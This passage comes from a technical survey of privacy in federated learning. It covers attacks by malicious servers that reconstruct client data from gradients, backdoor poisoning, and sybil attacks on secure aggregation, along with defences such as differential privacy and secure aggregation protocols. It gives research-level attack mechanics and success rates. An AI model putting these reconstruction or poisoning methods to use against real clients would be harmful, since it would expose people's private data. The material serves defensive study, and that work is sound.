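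These batches are no longer toy examples, although eight passages of 16 tokens total only 128 tokens. In both experiments, the server also sees a single client's update, which secure aggregation would hide. Even a sum of updates may not be safe, since *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a single curious client recovered exact sentences from such a sum.

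### Active attacks

An update from an ordinary model mixes examples together, but a malicious server can alter the model so that single examples stand out.

Early attackers changed the model's architecture, usually by inserting a fully connected layer next to the input, because dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients can recover the raw data. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, consider this easy to block. When a client loads the server's weights into its own copy of the model, standard machine-learning software either reports an error or ignores any layer that the copy lacks. Later attackers therefore kept the architecture and changed only the weights.

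One approach is to make a neuron respond only to examples within a narrow range of some feature, such as the average brightness of an image. The server wants exactly one image in the batch to fall in the range. If each of $B$ images falls in it with probability $1/B$, the chance of exactly one is

$$B \cdot \frac{1}{B}\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{B-1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{B-1} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

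for a large batch. No other width of range does better, so a server that fixes the range in advance gets nothing or a mixture more than 60% of the time.

SEER, an attack from 2024, avoids this limit by targeting a relative property, such as being the darkest image in the batch. Every batch has a darkest image, while a fixed brightness threshold may match no images or several. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder that cancels the gradients of the other images. According to Wang and Li, SEER isolated a single image more than 90% of the time, even in batches of 512. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. Each image's gradient therefore depends on the rest of the batch, which lets the model compare images. In Geminio, an attack from 2025, the attacker describes the desired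 images in words, such as "human faces", and tunes the model so that matching images dominate the gradient.

### Verifiable reconstruction

An attacker can recognise a blurred reconstruction of a photograph as a photograph, but a wrong row of census data looks as plausible as a correct one. This has encouraged the belief that tabular data are safer than images. Diana and colleagues tested that belief with an attack that lets the server identify which of its reconstructions are correct.

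The server in this attack may change the weights but not the architecture. It knows the range of each feature but, unlike the servers in many earlier attacks, has no sample of similar data. Clients are assumed to use the weights they receive without checking them. In the main experiments, the client sends a single gradient computed on its entire dataset, and the server can query the same dataset round after round.

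Each neuron has a boundary in the space of possible records and activates only for records on one side of it. If two neurons have parallel boundaries, the server can rescale their gradients and subtract one from the other. This cancels the contribution of every record that activates both neurons, leaving only the contributions of records in the slice between the boundaries. Over successive rounds, the server divides the occupied slices until each contains one record.

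An earlier attack, called CTP, used the same geometry but could not tell whether a slice held one record or several close together. It stopped dividing at a preset width, and the attacker had no good way to choose that width. Diana and colleagues instead compare what a slice returns in different rounds. A slice returns the vector

$$s = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

where the sum covers the records in the slice, and the coefficients $\beta_j$ depend on the model's errors. They change when the server sends different weights for the final layer. Suppose the slice contains only $(2, 3)$. A coefficient of 0.5 in one round and 0.2 in the next gives $(1.0, 1.5)$ and then $(0.4, 0.6)$, which point in the same direction. Now suppose it also contains $(4, 1)$, with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6. The results are $(2.2, 1.8)$ and $(2.8, 1.2)$, which point in different directions, so the server knows that it has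 a mixture. The full test checks several slices at once. Diana and colleagues prove that a mixture passes it with probability zero, provided that the records in the slice are linearly independent and a few technical conditions hold.

In a test on 2,048 Californian census records and a small network with 1,000 first-layer neurons, the new attack let the server recover every record within 11 rounds and verify them all by round 12. The server also recovered each person's income, which the model was meant to predict. CTP needed 20 rounds even with an ideal preset width. After four rounds, CTP had nearly 1,000 correct records, mixed with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not identify. The new attack produced no false records in this experiment. Verification matters most when recovery is incomplete, because an attacker with a hundred correct records among a thousand can do much less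 with them without knowing which ones are correct.

A dishonest server can still recover client data under ordinary federated averaging, but it recovers less and can no longer be certain that each record is correct. Diana and colleagues gave a client 1,024 records and let it take several local steps per round. After 30 rounds, the server had about 560 correct records and 18 false ones when the client made one pass over its data in batches of 128. With five passes, it had about 259 correct records and 27 false ones. The server recovered the most correct records when the client made two passes in batches of 512, which gave it 863 correct records and 116 false ones.

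A client's risk also depends on how many rounds it joins. In the Japanese keyboard run that Daly and colleagues described, each contributing phone took part in about 2.3 rounds on average. A malicious server could select one phone repeatedly, but the phone would have to be available and its data would have to stay the same. A hospital that takes part in every round with a fixed set of records is a much easier target.

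### Checking the model before training

A client can look for an active attack by examining the weights it receives, but this won't reveal a passive attack, because an honest-but-curious server sends the correct weights.

The creators of SEER also proposed an early test, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR). The client computes the gradient $g_i$ of each example in a batch and compares the longest with all the others combined. It does this for every fully connected and convolutional layer and keeps the highest value:

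$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{\text{layers}} \frac{\max_i \lVert g_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert - \max_i \lVert g_i \rVert}$$

Four gradients of length 1 give a value of 1/3. If one of them has length 9 instead, the value is 3. A value above 1 means that a single example outweighs the rest of the batch combined, which is a reason for suspicion.

Wang and Li found that D-SNR is good at detecting attacks that magnify one example. It rose from 0.0271 to infinity under Fishing, an attack of this type. But it stayed near zero under Robbing, which inserts a layer that extracts many examples at once, because no single gradient dominates. The inserted layer is still obvious when its weights are plotted, because they have a repeating pattern. D-SNR also misses SEER, which keeps the gradients of different examples similar in size.

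In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li propose a broader check. Before regular training, the client does a short warm-up:

1. It takes five training steps on 128 randomly chosen examples of its own.
2. After each step, it records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attackers usually target. These are the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer and, in language models, the first and last attention layers. For up to three batch-normalisation layers, it records the outputs instead.
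3. It compares each new value $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the earlier ones, using the score $Z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$.
4. If any score exceeds a threshold, the client sits out the round and sends nothing.

A manipulated model should change abnormally when the client starts training it on a normal task. This warm-up took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card, but Wang and Li did not time it on a phone.

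Wang and Li present the check as a defence against all known attacks of this kind, but tabulate results for only one, Fishing, which D-SNR already catches. In the attacked fully connected layers, the biases scored about $9.75 \times 10^{10}$ and the weights about 2,160. Scores in a benign model also rose during training, peaking below 4,000. A threshold of 4,000 would therefore have missed the altered weights and caught the attack only through the biases. Wang and Li report no false-alarm rate.

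For SEER, they mainly argue that the attack would not work in practice. Many modern networks have replaced batch normalisation with methods that normalise each example separately, and developers of federated systems often avoid it because its statistics differ from client to client. Several local steps would also overwrite the server's adjustments. This is a reasonable case against SEER, which becomes less effective after a few rounds of ordinary training. It doesn't apply to every attack, since those by Diana and colleagues and by Li and Li both recovered data after several local steps, and neither depends on batch normalisation.

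Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, also object that *Hear No Evil* monitors a fixed list of layers, so an attacker could use other layers. In their own defence, each client runs three checks. The first looks for neurons that are nearly identical or have suspiciously regular biases, because neurons in a normally trained layer learn different things. The other two compare the new model with the last one the client trained. A jump in errors on the client's data is typical of Geminio, and a sharp drop in gradient size is typical of SEER.

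Carletti and colleagues tested these checks against SEER, Geminio and two hand-designed attacks that their creators had described as stealthy. They ran each of 22 set-ups ten times, with 10 or 100 clients and non-IID image data. The clients detected every attack. False alarms occurred in fewer than 1% of honest rounds in 19 set-ups, but in two others the rates were 24% and 34%. More conservative thresholds reduced these two rates to about 4% with almost no loss of detection. Over 200 rounds, a 4% rate would still make a client skip about eight honest rounds.

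A client needs a recent model for the comparison. When only 30% of clients took part in each round, the checks still separated honest from manipulated models almost perfectly. Phones take part far less often, and a phone that joins for the first time has only a random model to compare with.

The perfect detection rate applies to attackers who were not trying to evade these checks. Carletti and colleagues expect that future attackers will need a model that behaves like a normally trained one on the client's data. They did not test the verifiable attack, which appeared five months later. However, that attack gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, which is the kind of pattern their first check is designed to detect. A client running the check would probably notice the attack, but Diana and colleagues assume that clients don't inspect the model for signs of one.

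### Is a malicious server realistic?

Yue and colleagues call the assumption of a fully compromised server "oftentimes too strong and unrealistic", because operators usually keep servers in controlled environments, whereas almost anyone can join as a client. They add that clients can detect many server-side attacks, so they study malicious clients instead. Kalikman and colleagues prefer the honest-but-curious server for similar reasons. Wang and Li go further and conclude that active attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems, because an attack cannot both extract data effectively and stay hidden.

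Boenisch and colleagues had argued the opposite in 2023, describing an occasionally malicious server that may need only two or three colluding employees. Insiders don't need to break into the server, and a controlled environment gives less protection against the people who control it. The argument shows that an attack is feasible, but neither side offers evidence of how often operators or their staff misuse training servers.

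The two sides also disagree about whether clients can detect manipulated weights. Boenisch and colleagues argued that clients have no foolproof way to distinguish these from the result of legitimate training, because a client sees the model only occasionally, doesn't know what data the others hold, and has to allow for randomness in training. The later experiments show that clients can catch the known attacks, with some false alarms. But checking weights would not expose a server that leaves the model unchanged but surrounds one client with sybils, because it doesn't show who else is in the cohort.

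The objection that malicious servers are unrealistic applies least to passive reconstruction, where the server keeps the updates and analyses them later. Such a server never has to send a suspicious model, and the recent results on text come from servers of this kind. Individual updates are therefore not safe to send just because a malicious server is unrealistic.

Whether clients can detect active attacks also depends on who writes their software. A hospital can run its own checks on every model before training. On phones, as Boenisch and colleagues point out, the company that operates the server usually also develops the client app, and owners have little access to it. A check in the app could still catch an outside intruder or an employee who can change the server but not the app, but it offers little protection against the company, which could leave the check out.

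## Noise added by the client instead of the server

A client that does not trust the server can use local differential privacy (DP), clipping its own update and adding noise before sending it.

### Clipping and noise

Suppose a model has two weights and a client's update is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the clipping norm $c$ is 1, the client divides both entries by 5 to get $(0.6, 0.8)$, an update of length 1 in the same direction. The client would leave an update shorter than 1 unchanged. It then adds to each entry a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma c$. With $\sigma = 2$, the random numbers might be 1.7 and −2.4, and the client would send $(2.3, -1.6)$. The server learns little from this message, because a very different update could easily have produced it.

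Central DP uses the same two operations in a different place:

| | Central DP | Local DP |
|---|---|---|
| What the client sends | Its exact update | Its clipped update plus noise |
| Who clips | The server, or the client with the server checking | The client |
| Noise | One draw with variance $\sigma^2c^2$ per weight, added to the sum | A draw with variance $\sigma^2c^2$ per weight from every client |
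| Whom the client must trust | The server, to keep the update private and to add the noise | Neither the server nor other clients |

Boenisch and colleagues explain that the noise in local DP depends only on $\sigma$ and $c$, so a client's protection is the same whatever other clients do. But the client has to trust the software that adds the noise, and on a phone this software usually comes from the company that runs the server.

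Local DP also works against a server that sends manipulated weights. The client clips its update after computing it, so the update's norm before noise is at most $c$ whatever weights the server sent. But if the server sends the same weights 100 times to a client whose data have not changed, it can average the 100 messages and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth. The client therefore has to track its total privacy loss itself and stop sending updates when it reaches its privacy budget.

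Boenisch and colleagues could reconstruct some examples much more clearly than others, even though every gradient was clipped and noised in the same way. The client clips each gradient based on its total length, but an attacker reads data from the part that belongs to a single neuron. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 weights has entries of 0.01, but if it is concentrated evenly on one neuron with 100 weights, the entries are 0.1. Noise of 0.05 per entry hides the first gradient but leaves the second partly readable, and hiding both would take much more noise.

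### Protecting a record or a client

Many systems described as local DP protect single records, not everything a client holds. The client trains with DP-SGD, which clips the gradient of each training example and adds noise at every local training step. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) uses this version for local DP, while its central DP protects whole clients. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore applies to a single record in one case and to a client's whole dataset in the other. If a client has 100 images and $\varepsilon = 3$ per image, the bound for all its images together is $\varepsilon = 300$, which is too weak to be a meaningful guarantee.

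Record-level noise also does little to hide what a client's records have in common. Naseri and colleagues tested an attack that infers one such property, race, from the updates of clients training a gender classifier on photographs of faces. Local DP did not stop the attack. Central DP should stop it in theory, but with ten clients, $\varepsilon = 4.7$ ruined the classifier, leaving it with 57% accuracy, and $\varepsilon = 8.1$ barely affected the attack, lowering its score from 87% to 85%.

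### Why local noise costs more accuracy

When $M$ clients each add independent noise, the variances add up. The sum of their updates carries noise with variance $M\sigma^2c^2$, and the server divides the sum by $M$ to get the average. In central DP the sum carries the noise of a single draw. The standard deviations of the noise in the average are therefore

$$\text{local: } \frac{\sqrt{M\sigma^2c^2}}{M} = \frac{\sigma c}{\sqrt{M}}, \qquad \text{central: } \frac{\sigma c}{M}$$

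With 100 clients, the noise in the averaged update has a standard deviation of $\sigma c/10$ under local DP and $\sigma c/100$ under central DP. Local DP would need 10,000 clients to match central DP with 100. The ratio of local to central noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so with 6,500 phones per round, local noise would be about 81 times as large.

Larger models make the problem worse, because every weight gets its own noise while the clipped update never exceeds length $c$. With a million weights and $\sigma = 1$, the noise in one client's message has a length of about $1{,}000c$. Averaging over 6,500 clients reduces this to about $12c$ under local DP, compared with $0.15c$ under central DP. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new direction each round and partly cancels out, but extra rounds use up more of the privacy budget. Engineers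 who use local DP usually choose a smaller $\sigma$ and accept a much larger $\varepsilon$.

### Measured losses

Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, compared both kinds of noise in two agricultural systems. One model outlines leaves in photographs from three sites in New York, and the other predicts the next day's water loss from soil and plants at ten Californian weather stations. The leaf score measures overlap with the correct outline, and the water score is $R^2$, the share of variation that the model explains. A perfect model scores 1 on either measure. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ applies to a single image or daily record.

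| Task | No noise | Central DP | Local DP | One site training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0.85 | 0.71 at $\varepsilon \ge 10$ | 0.55 at $\varepsilon = 100$ | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Water loss | 0.88 | 0.84 at $\varepsilon = 10.49$ | 0.83 at $\varepsilon \approx 63$ | 0.77 to 0.86 |

With local noise, every site would have got a better leaf model by training alone, even at $\varepsilon = 100$, which guarantees almost no privacy. On water loss, local DP did nearly as well as central DP, but with $\varepsilon = 63$, which allows an outcome to become about $10^{27}$ times as likely. Averaging over three or ten clients reduces noise very little, so these results don't show how local DP would perform with thousands of phones.

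*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports a similar conflict with genetic data, using a 2025 red-teaming exercise by the US standards institute NIST. Four clients trained a model to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacking server, colluding with one client, tried to work out which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. This is a form of membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data.

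| Noise | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 93% | 53% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 80% to 85% | 38% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 16% to 47% | 25% |

Guessing would give about 25% for the model and 26% for the attack. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the attack failed, but the model had learned little or nothing. At $\varepsilon = 200$ the model was useful and the attack was weaker, but the formal guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. Some records were still exposed at that level. In a separate test on one client, the attacker identified 4 of the 13 training records and wrongly flagged one of 103 other records. A model easily memorises its training data when there are so few records and so many variants, so this is a hard case for any defence.

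Naseri and colleagues had more success with $\varepsilon = 8.6$ per record on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A malicious server that isolated one of four clients and manipulated its model could identify training images with 91% accuracy. Local DP reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 82% to 68%.

Researchers have tried to preserve more accuracy by varying the noise during training or across the network's layers. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), fixed local noise made training unstable, while noise that adapted during training gave 5 to 7 percentage points more accuracy for the same privacy. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) adjusts the noise to each layer. It reached 22.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon = 0.16$, far above the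 1% expected from guessing but too low for most uses. It also set $\delta$ to 0.02, which allows a much greater chance that the privacy guarantee fails than the $10^{-5}$ used in most of the other experiments described here.

Clients can also share the work of adding noise, as in distributed differential privacy (DP). *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.9999 without noise, 0.9666 with distributed DP and 0.9357 with local DP on a simple prediction task.

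### Noise as a defence against backdoors

DP limits how much one record or client can change the model, so it should also limit poisoning. Naseri and colleagues tested this with 2,400 clients, each holding 100 images of handwritten digits. In each of 300 rounds, the server picked 1% of the clients, always including one attacker, who trained the model to classify any digit with a white pixel in the bottom-right corner as a 0. The table gives the results for no defence, clipping by the server at two limits, clipping with a little noise, and both kinds of DP.

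| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Clipping at 5, slight noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% |
| Central DP, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |

Both kinds of DP stopped most of the attacks at $\varepsilon = 3$. On this task, tight clipping did almost as well as central DP and reduced accuracy much less, although Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP protects better than clipping alone. Noise helped more on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor's success rate was 26% with clipping, 10% with local DP and 8% with central DP. However, clipping alone gives no privacy, and a client has little reason to accept a 30-point loss of accuracy unless it also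 wants to hide its data from the server.

The results for local DP also assume that the attacker adds the noise, which is plausible if the attacker can feed bad data to an app but cannot change its code. A Byzantine client can leave the noise out. Naseri and colleagues tested both cases with 100 clients, 30 of them attackers. The backdoor succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 35% when every client added local noise. When only the honest clients added it, the attack worked better than with no defence. They explain that noise and clipping restrict what honest clients can learn, so an attacker who skips both has more influence on the average.

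In central DP the server can prevent this by clipping every update to length $c$. It cannot do so in local DP, because the noise makes honest messages much longer than $c$. In the example with a million weights, the server would have to accept messages of length $1{,}000c$, and an attacker could use all of that length for the backdoor.

### How noise helps attackers

A server can try to filter out attackers who skip the noise, since their updates look unusual. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, using handwritten digits, record-level noise at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 30 clients per round. With two attackers and no filter, the backdoor's success rate was 41% if the attackers added the noise and 89% if they didn't.

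Filters made adding the noise the better choice for attackers. With six attackers, DeepSight, a filter that compares how the clients' models behave, kept only 4% of the malicious updates when the attackers skipped the noise, and the backdoor succeeded 11% of the time. When they added it, DeepSight kept every malicious update and the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time. With FLAME, adding the noise raised the success rate from 11% to 69%. The noise hides malicious updates by making all updates look alike. Li and colleagues also designed a coordinated attack that exploits this effect, and it reached an average success rate of 90.3% against six filters. Every countermeasure they tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

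Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that part of the weakness is unavoidable. Their simplest example is randomised response. Each of $n$ clients holds a private value $x_i$, either 1 or −1, and the server wants the average. For a small $\varepsilon$, a client sends its true value with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and the opposite value otherwise, which gives roughly $2\varepsilon$-local DP. The expected message is only $\varepsilon x_i$, so the server has to divide the average message by $\varepsilon$ to get an unbiased estimate. This also magnifies the messages of attackers. If $m$ of them send 1 where they would have sent −1, the estimate rises by

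$$\frac{2m}{\varepsilon n}$$

With 10,000 clients, 100 attackers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate rises by 0.2. If the same attackers had lied about their values but followed the protocol, the expected rise would have been only 0.02.

No cleverer protocol avoids this. Privacy requires each message to be almost independent of the client's data, so even a large change in the data changes the messages only slightly. A server that wants to detect the change must react strongly to small differences in the messages, and a few attackers can create such differences. Cheu and colleagues proved that for any non-interactive local protocol, one in which clients do not respond to each other's messages, the error in the average can be as large as the order of

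$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

The first term is the error from the noise that honest clients add, and the second is the error the attackers cause. The same $m/(\varepsilon n)$ term applies when the server averages gradients, so attackers can make the result useless if their share of the clients is on the order of $\varepsilon$. For word frequencies, the error also grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. With 10,000 words and $\varepsilon = 1$, attackers need to control only about 1% of the clients, up to a constant factor, to make the result useless.

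Federated training is interactive, because each model depends on earlier messages, so the theorem applies directly only to the averaging within one round. The magnification disappears at large $\varepsilon$, where messages follow the data closely but the privacy guarantee is weak. The theorem is consistent with the successful tests of local DP by Naseri and colleagues, because the attackers in those tests added the noise, whereas Cheu and colleagues let attackers send anything. Cheu and colleagues suggest that systems either verify that clients run the correct noise program or use cryptography to imitate central DP.

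Noise and filters can also fail together against a client who poisons the model to spy on others. Yue and colleagues found that a badly chosen defence against such a client could improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with no defence.

### Pruning and other lighter measures

Full local DP reduces accuracy so much that clients may prefer to alter their gradients in ways that reduce it less but provide no formal privacy guarantee.

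Clipping alone is the least demanding defence, but *CENSOR* (2025) reports that existing attacks often defeat it. The division attack still works because clipping the whole update scales the weight and bias gradients by the same factor. For example, dividing a weight gradient of $(1.0, 1.5)$ by a bias gradient of 0.5 gives the input $(2, 3)$. If clipping halves both gradients, the server receives $(0.5, 0.75)$ and 0.25, and the division still gives $(2, 3)$.

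With gradient pruning, or sparsification, a client sends only the largest entries of its gradient and sets the rest to zero. *CENSOR* describes this as not always effective, and Naseri and colleagues cite earlier work in which sharing only part of the gradient barely weakened inference attacks. The largest entries often carry the most information about the data, and a server that reconstructs data by search can ignore the missing entries and match only those it received. If the client in the example removes the bias gradient, the server can still work out from the weight gradients that the two input values are in the ratio 2 to 3. For a photograph, such ratios are enough to recover everything except the overall brightness.

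Soteria, another defence that *CENSOR* describes, in effect masks part of the gradient in one layer. The model can still converge, but the other layers' gradients remain unmasked, so a server can leave the masked layer out of its search.

Random perturbation without a privacy budget is stronger, but clients have to guess how much is enough. A small amount of noise stopped DAGER completely, but TIGER later recovered text despite the same amount of noise. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) introduces NODE, which is designed to let clients perturb gradients more heavily with less loss of accuracy. To a first approximation, NODE preserves the direction in which the error falls. In tests on photographs and chest X-rays, it balanced privacy and accuracy better than existing defences against several reconstruction attacks. Ren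 and Zhang also prove that it prevents reconstruction under certain conditions on how the gradients are distributed.

Such a proof covers less than DP, which limits every kind of inference. For example, a client can preserve the direction of descent by adding noise only at right angles to the gradient. A client with the gradient $(3, 0)$ might add $(0, 4)$ and send $(3, 4)$. This hides the gradient from a server that has no guess to test, but a server can check whether the client holds a particular record by computing that record's gradient and comparing it with the message. If the guess is $(3, 0)$, the message minus the guess is exactly perpendicular to the guess, which would almost never happen with a wrong guess. Such noise could therefore block reconstruction and still reveal whether a record was in the training data.

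## Secure aggregation and the problem of fake clients

With local DP, each client's noise stays in the total and makes the model less accurate. In secure aggregation, clients also add random numbers to their updates, but these cancel out when the server sums the updates. The server gets the exact sum, which is all it needs for averaging, and learns nothing about any single update beyond what the sum reveals.

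### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, or mask: 4 for clients 1 and 2, 2 for clients 1 and 3, and 6 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the first client adds the mask to its number and the second subtracts it from its own.

| Client | Private value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +4 +2 | 11 |
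| 2 | 7 | −4 +6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | −2 −6 | 1 |

The server adds 11, 9 and 1 to get 21, which is also the sum of 5, 7 and 9.

With masks this small, the server could still guess that a client sending 11 doesn't hold 500. Real protocols therefore use arithmetic that wraps around at some large number $R$, as a clock does at 12. If $R$ is 100, a client with the value 5 and a mask of 98 sends 3. When every mask is equally likely to be any number below $R$, every masked value is too, so the server learns only the sum.

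*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol of this kind for phones, which can communicate only through the server. Each phone publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key. Any two phones can combine their keys into a short secret that the server cannot compute, even though it delivers the public keys. Both phones then expand this secret into the same mask, a long list of random-looking numbers with one for each weight in the model, so they never have to send the mask.

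### When clients drop out

Suppose client 3 agrees on its masks and then loses its connection. The server has 11 and 9, which add up to 20, but the correct sum for the two remaining clients is 12. The extra 8 comes from client 3's masks, 2 and 6, which no longer cancel.

Clients prepare for dropouts with secret sharing. At the start, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, while $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. To share the number 6 with a threshold of two, for example, a client can choose a random line that starts at 6, such as $6 + 3x$, and hand out the points 9, 12 and 15. Two points determine the line and so its starting value, but a single point fits a line from any starting value. For higher thresholds, clients use curves instead of lines. When client 3 disappears, the others send the server their shares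 of its key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks and subtracts the extra 8.

But client 3 may only be slow. If its message of 1 arrives after the server has rebuilt its key, the server can reverse the masks, $1 + 2 + 6 = 9$, and read the private value. A malicious server could do this deliberately by falsely reporting that client 3 had dropped out. Each client $u$ therefore adds a second mask, which it generates from a random seed $b_u$ of its own and also splits into shares. Let $G$ be the procedure that expands a short secret into a mask, and $s_{u,v}$ the secret that clients $u$ and $v$ have in common. A client with the update $x_u$ then sends

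$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} G(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} G(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

The other clients reveal their shares of a client's key if it dropped out, or their shares of its seed if it finished. They never reveal both, so the second mask still hides a message that arrives late.

### How many clients must be honest

A malicious server might try to collect both kinds of shares by telling some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it had finished. In the version of the protocol for malicious servers, each client therefore signs the list of those who finished, and reveals its shares only after it has seen $t$ signatures on that list. An honest client signs one list, but a client colluding with the server may sign two. If $n_C$ of the $n$ clients collude, two conflicting lists can collect at most $(n - n_C) + 2n_C = n + n_C$ signatures between them. They cannot both reach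 the threshold as long as

$$2t > n + n_C$$

which is the condition in the proof by Bonawitz and colleagues. A curious server does not lie about who dropped out, so their proof for that case requires only that fewer than $t$ clients collude. They nevertheless give the same thresholds for both kinds of server, because $t$ also sets the minimum number of updates in the sum.

| Who colludes | Minimum $t$ | $t$ for 100 clients | Honest updates in the sum, at least |
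|---|---|---|---|
| The server alone | $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ | 51 | 51 |
| The server and up to $\lceil n/3 \rceil - 1$ clients | $\lfloor 2n/3 \rfloor + 1$ | 67 | 34 |

With 100 clients, the second row allows 33 of them to collude and another 33 to drop out.

A malicious server could also invent every other client in the cohort, because it delivers the public keys. It would then receive all the shares of a real client's secrets and could remove that client's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues call this a sybil attack. To prevent it, they assume a public-key infrastructure (PKI), in which a trusted third party tells each client which keys belong to which other clients. Without a PKI, the server must at least deliver the first set of keys honestly.

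The protocol is practical for medium-sized cohorts. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. In a simulation with 500 clients and 100,000 values, each client needed 0.85 seconds of computation. The server needed 2 seconds when every client finished but 62 seconds when 10% dropped out, because it had to recompute the masks between each missing client and every remaining one. A later protocol, from *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduced the overhead per client to roughly the logarithm of the number of clients, or a power of that logarithm.

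### Willow and other one-message protocols

In masking protocols, clients have to wait for one another. If ten phones become available per second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first phone may no longer be available when the last one joins. Gascón and Raykova (2026) report in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need to keep devices online for several rounds limited its use.

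Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, present a protocol in which each client sends a single message whenever it is ready. A small committee of other devices or servers, the decryptors, helps the server at the end:

1. The committee creates a public key and splits the matching secret key among its members.
2. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key of its own, then encrypts that key with the committee's public key. It sends both results to the server.
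3. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys.
4. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, which the server uses to decrypt the sum of the updates.

Suppose encrypting a number means adding a key to it. Clients with the values 5, 7 and 9 and the keys 30, 41 and 12 send 35, 48 and 21, which add up to 104. The committee reveals that the keys add up to 83, and the server subtracts this to get 21, the sum of the clients' values. Willow uses a form of encryption with the same additive property, in which a short key can hide a long update. The committee's work therefore doesn't depend on the size of the model. For updates of 100,000 values, each client uploads less than 500 kilobytes, and the server spends about 0.4 seconds on each client.

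A dishonest client that sees the other clients' messages could exploit this additive property to learn another client's key. If it submits the encrypted keys of clients 1 and 2 with their signs reversed, the total becomes $30 + 41 + 12 - 71 = 12$, which is client 3's key. The attacker can do this without knowing any of the keys, so Willow requires each client to prove that it knows the key it encrypted, without revealing it. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that ruling out such attacks takes a stronger kind of proof than the original security argument assumed.

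Willow tolerates any number of dishonest clients, but more than half of the decryptors must be honest. If the server may be malicious, a second committee of verifiers, also with an honest majority, must check that the server counted each contribution at most once and did not submit a small subset for decryption. In Willow, the verifiers' total work grows in proportion to the number of clients. Hafezi and colleagues reduced this work to checking a proof, which for 8 million clients is under 60 kilobytes and takes a verifier less than a second to check.

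Others have criticised how much the committee has to do. According to *DisAgg* (2026), committee members must take part in two rounds of setup and two of decryption. In *OPA* (2024), a rival protocol, members communicate only once per aggregation, but ordinary clients send more data as the committee grows.

None of this establishes that the clients are real. Unlike the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, Willow needs a PKI only for committee members, so anyone can join at any time. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves Willow open to a sybil attack by a malicious server, and suggest DP as a mitigation. The abstract for TACITA, another one-message protocol, likewise says that Willow and OPA let the server manipulate the aggregation and provide DP at best (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2025). TACITA is meant to prevent this manipulation, but it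 relies on a PKI for the clients.

The server could also put sybils on the committee. Bell-Clark and colleagues place no constraints on how decryptors are chosen as long as most of them are honest. A committee of 100, the size in their experiments, is easier to vet than a million phones, but a server that fills it with sybils can decrypt any individual update.

### Splitting the noise among the clients

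An exact sum can still leak information about the people who contributed to it, especially in a small cohort. Distributed DP adds noise to the sum without relying on the server. Each of the $M$ clients in the cohort clips its update to length $c$ and adds noise with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 c^2}{M-1}$$

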